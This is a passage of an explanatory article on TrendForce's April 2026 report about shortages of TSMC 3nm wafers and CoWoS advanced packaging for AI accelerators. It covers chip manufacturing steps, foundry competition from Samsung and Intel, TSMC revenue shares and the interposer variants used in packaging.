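# TrendForce's April 2026 report on 3nm wafer and CoWoS packaging shortages

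## What TrendForce reported, and how an AI chip is made

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations behind AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia and Google design these chips but have no factories to make them, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). On 30 April 2026, the market-research firm TrendForce argued in a one-page press release, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), that competition in AI had become competition for this manufacturing capacity. It focused on shortages of silicon wafers made with the 3nm process, one of the newest in volume production, and of capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining processors and memory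 into a single package.

TrendForce is based in Taipei and has more than 200 staff. It grew out of DRAMeXchange, a memory-chip market research platform that its chairman, Kevin Lin, founded in 2000, and it now also covers foundries, displays, AI servers and solar power. Companies buy its reports, price data and advice. According to TrendForce's *About Us* page, more than 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies.

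The release is a short public version of TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026), a six-page report dated 28 April. Only clients get the full text, but the table of contents is public. It lists data on the world's annual capacity for 2.5D packaging (the family of methods that includes CoWoS) from 2023 to 2027, the quarterly split of TSMC's 3nm output among its customers in 2025 and 2026, and three foundries' plans to expand 3nm and 2nm production between 2023 and 2030.

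In the order of the release, TrendForce's claims are these:

1. AI demand has surged since 2023 and created bottlenecks in 3nm to 2nm wafers and in advanced packaging. The CoWoS shortage has spread to production equipment, substrates (the boards under the packaged chips) and packaging materials.
2. Nvidia saw capacity tightening before most others and booked large volumes early. Its bookings covered 4nm and 3nm wafers, CoWoS, a heat-stable glass cloth called T-glass, substrates, circuit boards, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and solid-state drives.
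3. Google and other large technology companies also had strong demand but secured critical components late, and the resulting shortages held back their products.
4. AI chips are getting larger, so each one uses more wafer area and more packaging. TSMC keeps expanding CoWoS and still cannot meet demand. Customers have therefore turned to the packaging contractors SPIL and Amkor, and to two alternative methods, Intel's EMIB and SPIL's FOEB.
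5. The shortage of 2.5D packaging will begin to ease slightly by 2027, helped by those outside orders and by TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.
6. AI chips are moving from 4nm to 3nm while most high-end phone and PC processors have yet to leave 3nm for 2nm. Both groups need the same production lines, and TSMC, which runs most of them, is hurrying to build more.
7. The world's 3nm capacity will exceed its 5/4nm capacity by the end of 2026. By 2027 it will rank second only to 28nm, a much older generation that still makes many ordinary chips.

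TrendForce includes 2nm in its opening claim but later remarks that phone and PC processors have not moved to 2nm in large numbers. These can both be true because a new process starts with few production lines, which a modest number of orders will fill. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relays Taiwanese press reports that customers had already booked all of TSMC's 2nm capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, still found all three in short supply in September 2026.

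### The evidence behind the claims

These are an analyst firm's estimates and judgements. TrendForce describes its method only in general terms on its *About Us* page. It says its analysts collect first-hand information from equipment brands, contract manufacturers and suppliers, combine it with secondary sources, and build models of capacity and technology. Such estimates are hard to replace because TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation but not the monthly capacity of each. They also depend on what suppliers choose to tell analysts, and TrendForce does not say in the release whom it asked or how much their answers differed.

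Apart from dates and the names of process generations, the only quantity in the release is the 60% increase in CoWoS capacity, and TrendForce gave no base for it. TrendForce also did not say whether the figure refers to the production rate at year-end or to output over the whole year, which is what a customer waiting for chips cares about. Suppose TSMC's monthly rate climbs steadily from 100 units at the end of 2026 to 160 at the end of 2027. The year-end rate is then up by 60%, and the average over 2027 is 130. If the rate had risen steadily from 60 to 100 during 2026, annual output grows by about 63%, but if it had risen only from 90 to 100, annual output grows by about 37%.

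Other analysts published more figures. A month earlier, Zeng (2026) wrote in *Foundry 2.0*, for the research firm IDC, that TSMC had raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for 3nm and 125,000 for CoWoS. TrendForce does publish other figures. In a release on the foundry business, which the trade site EMSNow carried as *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*, it forecast industry revenue of about $218.8 billion and growth of around 32% for TSMC. The most likely reason the April release omits capacity data is commercial, since clients pay for that data and the release ends by directing readers to the sales department.

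Some of the claims are also easier to test than others. The claim that CoWoS has been short for years is easy to support, since TrendForce's *CoWoS Capacity Shortage Challenges AI Chip Demand* (2024) reported the shortage in February of that year. (That article comes from TrendForce News, which works independently of the firm's researchers.) The forecast that 3nm will overtake 5/4nm has a clear date, but checking it requires someone's estimate of both capacities. The prediction "ease slightly" is weak because almost any improvement would satisfy it. The claim about Google is the least specific, since TrendForce did not name the components that Google lacked or the products affected.

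SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) retells the release a week later, adding no new data but changing small details. For example, TrendForce expected the packaging shortage to begin easing "by 2027", while SemiMedia has it easing "in 2027", which could mean a year's difference for a buyer.

### From design to server

The goods on TrendForce's list enter production at different points, so each can delay an accelerator at a different stage. This section follows Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell GPU, as an example. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Rubin among several accelerators whose designers chose TSMC's 3nm process.

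Rubin starts as a layout in software. Engineers place billions of transistors and the wiring between them, following the rules of one foundry's process, because each process allows different shapes, spacings and voltages. They send the final layout to the foundry, which has it made into a set of masks, the patterned plates through which a machine projects light. TrendForce said engineers finalize the layout of most chips one to three years ahead.

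The foundry then works on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across, making many chips on each at once. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes a pattern through a mask, etches or fills the exposed areas, polishes the surface and repeats the steps for the next layer. A 3nm wafer spends months in the factory. The label "3nm" (N3 in TSMC's own naming) refers to a generation of manufacturing process, which TSMC has run in volume since late 2022, and does not match any measured length on the chip. Foundries count capacity in wafers per month. The first shortage is of 3nm wafers, which Rubin needs, as do rival accelerators, phone processors and PC processors.

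Each wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles. The foundry tests them, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Lithography machines can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a die. This maximum area is called the reticle limit. Roughly sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer, and some will have defects. Rubin's main processor uses two such dies, so even a wafer without defects would yield only about thirty GPUs.

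A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if the data had to cross an ordinary circuit board, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a vertical stack of memory dies with connections running through them, and a stack of the generation that Rubin uses has 2,048 data lines. Memory companies make these stacks in their own factories, on separate wafers from the ones TSMC processes on its 3nm lines. Nvidia also booked HBM early.

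Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory. No circuit board can hold thousands of wires in so small a space, so the packager sets the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which is the order of assembly. Chips go onto a wafer full of interposers, and each finished assembly then goes onto a substrate. Zeng's two figures therefore measure different things, because a 3nm wafer holds processor dies and a CoWoS wafer holds interposers. A factory cannot use one in place of the other. Packaging also needs its own machines, which TrendForce says are in short supply.

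The package substrate is a layered board a few centimetres across or larger. Fine contacts on its upper side connect to the silicon assembly, and its inner layers link these to the coarser contacts of a circuit board and carry power to the chip. Silicon and ordinary board materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a large substrate tends to warp during assembly and pull its joints apart. To counter this, manufacturers use T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that expands very little. DIGITIMES's *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* dates the shortage of this cloth to the end of 2024, well before the April release. Substrates and T-glass are both on TrendForce's list. One proposed way to avoid needing them is CoWoP, a method SPIL and Nvidia are developing. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, it mounts the chips and their interposer directly on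 the circuit board, without a substrate.

The finished package usually goes onto a printed circuit board with power supplies and connectors. A manufacturer then builds several of these boards into a server, along with general-purpose processors, networking chips and solid-state drives. Circuit boards and drives, the last items on the list, are far less specialized than a 3nm wafer, but a server cannot ship without them.

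An accelerator needs every part, so the scarcest one limits how many can be finished, which explains the contrast between Nvidia and Google. A company with wafers for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 80,000 and HBM for 60,000 can finish only 60,000, and the surplus waits in storage. Outsiders also have trouble ranking the shortages, because they can't see how short the other parts would be if supply of the scarcest one improved.

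### "Dominated" or "sole supplier"

The wording varies on how completely all of this depends on TSMC. In the English release, TrendForce called 3nm capacity "currently dominated by TSMC", and a few paragraphs later described "a temporary single-supplier dynamic dominated by TSMC". These are different claims, since dominating a market implies having competitors in it. SemiMedia uses the mildest wording, calling TSMC "the main supplier". Accounts of the Chinese version use the strongest, describing TSMC as the exclusive supplier for now.

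TSMC is not literally the sole supplier of 3nm-class chips. Samsung announced 3nm production in 2022, some months before TSMC did, and Intel makes server processors on a process of the same class, which it calls Intel 3. The client report's table of contents refers to "three major foundries", which implies that TrendForce also counts more than one company in this business.

A more defensible meaning concerns foundry service, which requires selling a 3nm process to outside customers in large volumes, with enough working dies on each wafer, rather than just having the process. TrendForce seems to have meant at least this when it wrote that Samsung and Intel remain behind TSMC in "3 nm foundry progress". Intel also buys 3nm wafers from TSMC for some of its PC processors, so one of the two alternatives to TSMC is competing for TSMC's capacity.

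The phrase makes most sense, though, at the level of a single chip. Once Nvidia has laid out Rubin according to TSMC's rules, Samsung could not manufacture it from the same files, even with spare capacity and a flawless process. Nvidia would have to redo much of the physical design, test it again and pay for new masks. So every 3nm chip designed for TSMC has exactly one supplier, whatever the state of the wider market, which is why TrendForce's remark that designs are final years in advance matters so much. The dependence is "temporary" in the sense that it lasts until a company designs its next chip and can choose again. New TSMC factories, which TrendForce mentions in the next sentence, would relieve the shortage but not change this dependence.

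Later reporting fits this reading fairly well. Early in 2026, TechInsights reported in *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) that TSMC's 3nm capacity was full through 2026 and 2027, and that some major customers were considering Samsung's and Intel's advanced processes. In June, Li (2026) reported in *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* that Google and Nvidia were exploring Intel as a backup for manufacturing and packaging. On 30 November, DIGITIMES reported in *台積產能吃緊 三星有望趁勢搶下AWS、Google下一代伺服器CPU訂單* (2026) that Samsung was in line for orders from Google and Amazon's cloud division AWS. The June report concerned next-generation AI processors and the November one next-generation server processors, for which customers can still choose a foundry. Neither order is confirmed. Customers who look elsewhere may also keep some of their chips at TSMC. TVBS reported that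 Qualcomm was considering Samsung for some of its cheaper phone chips while keeping its high-end ones at TSMC, where competition for advanced capacity was growing fiercer.

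## Why 3nm wafers ran short

TSMC had been making 3nm chips in volume for more than three years when TrendForce published its release. For most of that time, phones and PCs used the bulk of the output. The shortage began when designers of AI accelerators started using the same production lines while phone and PC companies were still on them. TSMC had not built enough lines for both groups, and neither Samsung nor Intel could take the orders TSMC couldn't fill.

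### Two groups on the same lines

Phone chips usually come first on a new process because they are small. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of working dies, is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If a young process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre yields about 74%, and an accelerator die of eight square centimetres, close to the reticle limit, yields about 9%. Once the foundry has cut the defect rate to 0.1, the yields are about 90% and 45%. Designers of large chips add spare circuits so that they can still sell some dies with defects, but they have a good reason to wait for the defect rate to fall.

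SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2026 that the first version of TSMC's 3nm process, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. More customers adopted N3E, a later version that is cheaper because it needs far fewer extreme ultraviolet lithography steps. Nvidia's accelerators meanwhile stayed on 4nm, a refinement of TSMC's 5nm process. They would eventually have to move, because once a die has reached the reticle limit, only a denser process can fit more transistors on it.

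By 2026 the main customers for 3nm were these:

| Customer | Chips on TSMC's 3nm process |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU, Vera server processor, NVLink 6 switch |
| Google | TPU v7 and the TPU v8 versions that follow it |
| Amazon (AWS) | Trainium3 |
| AMD | MI350X; supporting dies of the MI400, whose compute dies use 2nm |
| Meta | MTIA, in much smaller volumes |
| Apple | A17 to A19 iPhone processors, M3 to M5 Mac processors |
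| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8 Elite phone processors |
| MediaTek | Dimensity phone processors, some car and PC chips |
| Intel | Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors |

The list comes from SemiAnalysis, and much of it has no official confirmation because TSMC seldom discusses individual customers. Chen provided some support in September, reporting that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that AWS's chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3nm capacity as it sent more AI chip designs to production. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, named another 3nm product, the HBM base die, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), two weeks before TrendForce's release. A base die sits at the bottom of an HBM stack and controls the memory dies above it.

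TrendForce placed the accelerators' move to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, which is broadly right, although the companies moved at different times. AMD had already adopted 3nm for the MI350X, and Google had TPU v7 in production during 2025. Amazon began producing Trainium3 wafers in early 2026 to prepare for a large rise in output in the second half. Nvidia's Rubin was the main cause of the growth in demand, but SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell GPUs than Rubins in 2026, so much of Nvidia's demand for 3nm was still to come.

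Phone and PC companies had barely begun to move from 3nm to 2nm. The newer process entered high-volume production only in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It earned too little in the first quarter of 2026 to appear in TSMC's revenue breakdown, but reached 8% of revenue by the third quarter. TrendForce's description was therefore accurate in April but was becoming outdated by the autumn.

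SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting server processors and network chips as well as accelerators. That would leave very little for phones in 2027. Many phone chips were due to move to 2nm by then anyway, and SemiAnalysis thought the shortage was speeding up the move.

Phones were also the most likely source of relief in 2026. Expensive memory was pushing up phone prices, and SemiAnalysis saw signs that phone sales would fall by a low double-digit percentage, although chip companies had ordered wafers for slight growth. SemiAnalysis estimated that phones would use 437,000 3nm wafers over the year, and that a quarter of these could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is about six Rubins per wafer, whereas a wafer without defects would yield about thirty. Defects must account for part of the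 difference, and the estimate may also allow for the server processors and network chips that go with each GPU. The relief also depends on which phones sell badly. High-end phones are the ones that use 3nm, and Wei said in April that they were doing better, although the phone and PC markets had softened a little.

Server processors added to the pressure on wafer supply during the year. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, rely on general-purpose processors as well as accelerators. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, that agents were reviving demand for general-purpose processors in AI data centres. These processors use the same kind of advanced process as accelerators, and TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between the two. TrendForce had mentioned only phone and PC processors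 as competing with accelerators for 3nm wafers.

The size of the resulting gap is uncertain. On the July call, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders suggested that his colleagues were assuming demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that in October Wei still called it large and could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

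Customers' forecasts can overstate demand, since anyone who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more. Wei acknowledged the problem in July, joking that every customer told him the truth but that all the truths put together were not the truth. TSMC checks the forecasts against progress on the data centres that will house the chips, which should catch some of the exaggeration.

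### The change in TSMC's revenue

TSMC counts 4nm as part of 5nm when it breaks down its wafer revenue by process. The third-quarter figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from its results releases: TSMC (2023), TSMC (2024) and TSMC (2025). The rest come from its earnings calls. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) is a Chinese transcript of the latest of these calls.

| Quarter | 2nm | 3nm | 5nm, including 4nm |
|---|---|---|---|
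| Third quarter 2023 | – | 6% | 37% |
| Third quarter 2024 | – | 20% | 32% |
| Third quarter 2025 | – | 23% | 37% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | – | 28% | 35% |
| First quarter 2026 | – | 25% | 36% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 8% | 33% | 28% |

During 2026, 3nm's share rose from 25% to 33% and overtook 5nm's, which fell from 36% to 28%. Measuring from the first quarter makes the rise look larger, because 3nm had already reached 28% at the end of 2025. Its share probably fell in the first quarter because TSMC's phone revenue dropped 11%.

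Sales of 5nm wafers held roughly steady even though their share of revenue fell, because TSMC's total revenue grew from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third. If wafers made up the same part of that total in both quarters, revenue from 3nm grew by about 72% (0.33 × 46.7 divided by 0.25 × 35.9), while revenue from 5nm grew by about 1%. Demand for the older lines evidently continued as accelerators moved to 3nm, which fits the expectation that Blackwell would outsell Rubin in 2026. This makes the shortage harder to fix, because any 5nm equipment TSMC converts to 3nm must come from a process that still earns as much as before.

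The mix of customers also changed. TSMC's high-performance computing category, which covers accelerators and server and PC processors, rose from 55% of total revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 32% to 21%.

TrendForce forecast that 3nm capacity would pass 5/4nm capacity by the end of 2026. Revenue figures alone can't prove this, because a 3nm wafer sells for more than a 5nm wafer. TSMC can earn more from 3nm while still processing more wafers at 5nm.

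### Why TSMC had too few lines

Wei said in April that TSMC had historically not added capacity to a process once the process reached its capacity target. This practice suited customers like phone companies, which use the newest process for their best chips and move to its successor a few years later. A new factory takes two to three years to build and, by Wei's estimate, another one or two to reach full output, so a factory started at the height of demand for a process might open just as the biggest customers were leaving. TSMC also prefers to reserve its land in Taiwan for the newest process, because that process's production engineers need to work closely with researchers.

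AI disrupted this pattern because a second group of customers arrived before the first had left. SemiAnalysis argues that TSMC reacted too slowly, since the AI computing boom began in late 2022 but its capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025.

The criticism is fair but relies on hindsight. A factory would have needed to be under construction by about 2023 to produce large volumes in 2026. In the third quarter of 2023, 3nm made up 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and the company's total revenue in dollars was 14.6% lower than a year earlier. TSMC had little reason then to build more 3nm lines for customers who were still designing 4nm chips.

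TSMC dropped the practice in 2026, but the first of its new 3nm factories will not start volume production until 2027. Until then, much of any increase has to come from existing buildings. TSMC cannot simply buy more machines, because it is short of cleanroom space, the filtered halls where chipmaking machines stand. SemiAnalysis expected the 3nm lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed that rating by working the machines harder and sending some processing steps to other factories.

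### What Samsung and Intel could offer

SemiAnalysis agreed with TrendForce that Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC, and called TSMC's technical lead clear. Yields would be the most useful evidence, but foundries treat them as trade secrets, so outsiders have no official figures for comparing the three companies. Yields matter especially for AI chips. By the formula above, a foundry with 0.3 defects per square centimetre could still run a reasonable business in phone chips, but a customer with the largest accelerator dies would lose nine in ten of them to defects.

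Customer orders are easier to check. SemiAnalysis reported that Samsung had won notable ones, securing Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips and entering Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Neither success is good evidence that a company short of 3nm wafers could turn to Samsung. Tesla was also developing both chips with TSMC. On TSMC's April call, Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham said the Nvidia product was the LPU, a type of AI processor that Nvidia gained through an acquisition and that was at Samsung for historical reasons. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation, so Samsung may not keep the order.

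The case for Intel rested more on politics. SemiAnalysis noted that Intel had the US administration's backing and that companies that gave it work could expect some goodwill in Washington. Intel was gaining AI business from Google's and Amazon's chips, but that business was in packaging, which does not increase the supply of 3nm wafers. In July, TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) still described the prospect of Intel and Samsung picking up TSMC's excess demand as market speculation.

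In April, Wei called Intel a formidable competitor. But when Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that customers were leaving mainly because capacity was tight, Wei did not offer another reason. If Hariharan was right, these customers wanted available wafers more than a rival's technology, and some may return once TSMC has room. By the autumn, TSMC did not seem worried. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cited supply-chain sources who thought the October earnings call showed the company asserting its bargaining power more openly.

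### Why a design cannot simply move

A company that moves a chip from TSMC to another foundry has to redo its own layout and get a new version of every circuit block it licenses from suppliers. Chips contain many of these ready-made blocks, such as the interface between a processor and its HBM. Suppliers lay out and test the blocks separately for each process, so some may be slower on the new process or may not exist for it yet.

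The company then needs test chips, which are small trial designs that the foundry makes on real wafers. Engineers use them to measure how the transistors and licensed blocks behave, because simulations predict this imperfectly. An advanced wafer spends months in the factory, so each round of testing and correction takes a large part of a year.

TSMC reduces the work for customers who stay. For example, the design rules of its planned A13 process are compatible with those of the slightly older A14, so customers can reuse their circuit blocks. A customer moving to Samsung or Intel gets no such help, and the more blocks it has already paid to prepare for TSMC, the more expensive leaving becomes compared with staying.

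Estimates of how long a change takes differ because they cover different stages of the work. TrendForce's estimate of one to three years starts from the finished design. On its January call, TSMC said customers now engage with it at least two to three years ahead. Wei gave the longest estimate in July, about five years, which includes learning a new technology, making test chips, preparing capacity and raising output.

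Wei has an obvious interest in making switching foundries sound difficult, and the five years he gives include time to prepare capacity. A customer could probably switch faster if a rival had a proven process and idle production lines, but still too slowly to help with the 2026 shortage. Even if production began only a year after the final design, a company selling chips in 2026 had chosen its foundry by 2025.

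Tesla got around this by preparing its chips for two foundries from the start. This gives it a second source of supply, but it must pay for much of the physical design and testing twice. The extra cost is easier to justify for a company that expects to sell many chips or worries more about a shortage than the expense. The company has to decide years before it knows whether there will be a shortage.

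### Whether wafers or packaging set the limit

From 2023, CoWoS packaging was the best-known obstacle to making more AI chips. SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that the packaging shortage was easing and that silicon manufacturing capacity had replaced it as the obstacle, with TSMC's 3nm wafers among the biggest constraints. The 3nm lines were full, and customers had no good substitute for them. Packaging was also scarce, but customers could get some of it outside TSMC. SemiAnalysis added that TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity around the expected supply of 3nm wafers, because packaging lines can't run without processors to package.

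Hariharan said on the April call that TSMC's customers all seemed to describe wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei did not disagree, though he said later in the call that packaging was also very tight.

His remarks in July are harder to reconcile with it. Wei said that packaging was now so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he would welcome other suppliers because their packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers. If so, packaging was the tighter limit for at least some customers. On the same call, however, he described the gap in 3nm and newer processes as very big. He also said that TSMC's bottleneck was sometimes in making wafers and sometimes in later stages, and that machines for testing finished chips had run short.

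These statements are compatible because the two shortages affect different sets of products. Phone processors need 3nm wafers but not CoWoS, while Blackwell GPUs need CoWoS but use 4nm wafers. Nvidia was still shipping more Blackwell GPUs than Rubin GPUs, so a strong year for Blackwell could fill the packaging lines without using any 3nm wafers. SemiAnalysis was also considering all the packaging customers could find, including Intel's, while Wei was talking only about TSMC's.

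For chips that need both 3nm wafers and CoWoS packaging, such as Rubin, the limit can quickly shift from one to the other. If TSMC sizes its packaging to match its wafers, as SemiAnalysis believes, neither will be far ahead. Suppose there are wafers for 100 accelerators and packaging for 105. Adding 10% more wafers would raise output only to 105, because packaging would then be the limit. TSMC's 3nm revenue grew by much more than 10% between the first and third quarters of 2026, so the limit could plausibly have shifted from wafers to packaging between March and July, although TSMC has not published the packaging figures that would confirm it.

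SemiAnalysis's ranking of the shortages was probably right in March, but it did not hold for the whole year. TrendForce had listed wafers and packaging as simultaneous shortages without ranking them, which fits the later evidence better. SemiAnalysis did warn that accelerators made from wafers freed by weak phone sales would also need packaging and memory, and that customers who obtained more processors would soon have to find more HBM.

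## How CoWoS packaging works, and why it has been short since 2023

Most chips go into simple packages. A contractor fixes the die to a small board, connects it and covers it with plastic. CoWoS is closer to chipmaking because it needs a cleanroom, lithography machines and very fine copper wiring, and the parts that go into one package can cost thousands of dollars. TSMC's *CoWoS®* dates volume production to 2012, so the company had a decade of experience when AI orders surged in 2023, but it did not have enough production lines. By the end of 2025 it had about seven times its 2022 capacity and was still turning down work.

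### From interposer to finished package

TSMC makes the interposer first. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, describes the process. In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is silicon. Etching machines cut deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer, and copper fills them to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that carry power and signals down to the substrate. Lithography machines then pattern layers of horizontal wiring that connect the dies to each other. TSMC also builds capacitors into the silicon to steady the voltage. A gap in the copper or a short between two wires can ruin the whole interposer.

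An interposer has no transistors, so it doesn't need an advanced process. TrendForce noted in February 2024 that TSMC mostly used a 65nm process, which is about twenty years old. Making the vias is the hard part. In the same article, J.P. Morgan analysts blamed the CoWoS shortage mainly on interposers, because new via-making machines took a long time to arrive and existing ones had to stop regularly for cleaning and inspection. Other foundries can also make interposers. UMC was expanding its interposer production in 2023, and DIGITIMES's *News tagged CoWoS* (2026) lists a US$2 billion agreement, signed in October 2026, for GlobalFoundries to make silicon interposers for TSMC.

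Next, a bonding machine places the processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer. Their makers have already tested them, so only working parts should get this far. Solder balls called microbumps, 30 to 60 micrometres apart, form the joints. At a spacing of 40 micrometres, an 800-square-millimetre die has room for half a million. If the machine places a die slightly off, bumps can miss their contacts or touch their neighbours. Heat melts the solder but also bends the silicon, which can lift a corner of the die and leave joints open.

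A liquid resin called underfill then flows into the narrow gap under the dies and hardens around the joints to support them. Trapped bubbles leave some joints unsupported. A second resin, the moulding compound, fills the space between the dies and turns the wafer into a solid disc. Resin shrinks as it hardens and expands more than silicon when heated, so the disc tends to warp, but it has to be flat for the machines in the next steps.

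The vias still end inside the silicon at this point, so the packager grinds the back of the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre to expose them, then adds larger solder bumps to connect it to the substrate. Silicon this thin cracks and curls easily. *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) reports an interview with Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, about a crisis over thin interposers in the early days of CoWoS, when the yield was 0%. TSMC and its development partner Xilinx, a designer of reprogrammable chips, had to solve the problem before they had a product to sell.

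A saw then cuts the wafer into separate assemblies, and a careless cut can chip an edge or start a crack. The packager solders each assembly to a substrate, adds more underfill, and fits a metal ring to keep the package flat or a lid to carry away heat. A lid needs a heat-conducting film beneath it, and a gap in the film makes the processor overheat. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) calls the work on the wafer CoW and the mounting on the substrate oS. CoW is the more demanding of the two.

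If a finished package fails its final test, the packager usually has to throw away every die in it, because it cannot replace an HBM stack once the resin has hardened. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, gave the example of a package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks, where one failure wastes hundreds or thousands of dollars. He reported that analysts thought this risk and thin margins made packaging contractors slow to invest. The loss has grown since then, as HBM now accounts for nearly half the cost of a packaged GPU, according to a column DIGITIMES published in September 2026.

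The risk also rises with the number of parts. If a packager attaches each part correctly 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages with three processor dies and eight HBM stacks will work (0.99¹¹). For 98% of packages to work, the packager has to attach each part correctly about 99.8% of the time.

### Three kinds of interposer

TSMC offers CoWoS with three kinds of interposer:

| Variant | Interposer | Finest line width | In volume production since | AI chips |
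|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | Below 1 micrometre | 2012 | Nvidia H100, Microsoft Maia 200 |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer with copper wiring | 2 micrometres | 2023 | – |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges in moulded resin | 0.8 micrometres in the bridges | 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell, recent AMD accelerators, Meta MTIA 400 |

CoWoS-R has a polymer interposer with no silicon. The polymer is flexible, so it absorbs some of the stress when the dies and substrate expand by different amounts. But its wires are wider, so fewer fit between a processor and its memory. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026) relays a September 2026 TrendForce survey of the leading AI chips, and the chips it covers use the S and L versions.

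The S version was the usual choice for AI chips until designers wanted more silicon and memory than it could easily hold. An interposer above the reticle limit needs several exposures, and the wires from each must line up exactly at the seams. Hu and colleagues describe an interposer of about 2,500 square millimetres, which they count as three reticles of 830 square millimetres each. It took four masks. More masks would slow production and make the seams harder to align.

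Defects are the other difficulty. The yield formula for dies, e^(−AD), gives a yield of about 61% for an interposer of 25 square centimetres, even on a very clean process with 0.02 defects per square centimetre. TSMC would also get only about twenty interposers of this size from a wafer, so each bad one is a noticeable loss.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the wiring must be finest. TSMC forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places small silicon bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat. It then adds a layer of wiring and mounts the processor dies and HBM on top, much as in CoWoS-S. The bridges carry signals between neighbouring dies, and the copper posts carry power and other signals straight down. At 0.02 defects per square centimetre, a bridge of one square centimetre would yield about 98%, and TSMC can test the bridges and discard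 bad ones before assembly. TSMC also no longer needs to stitch exposures together.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on a package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. They put it through 1,500 cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C, 264 hours of damp heat and 1,500 hours at 150 °C, and found no significant change in electrical resistance. The resin appeared to cushion the stress caused by the silicon and substrate expanding by different amounts. The results show that the structure can survive these conditions, but each test circuit linked at most a few hundred connections, far fewer than a working accelerator contains.

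Sources disagree on how large the S version can be. Chip Scale Review (2023) judged the yield loss at three reticles too high, while TSMC still offers it up to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends the other two versions beyond that. TrendForce attributed the limit to physics in its September survey, but the reported problems sound more like rising costs, which would explain why customers switched at different sizes. Microsoft's Maia 200 still uses the S version, which TrendForce described as suitable for two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. However, TrendForce expected Microsoft and AWS to adopt the L version in 2027.

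In spring 2024, TrendForce's *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity* (2024) reported that the change to CoWoS-L made packaging more complex and that testing it would take time. TrendForce did not expect significant volumes of Nvidia's first Blackwell products until the last quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025.

### How the shortage began

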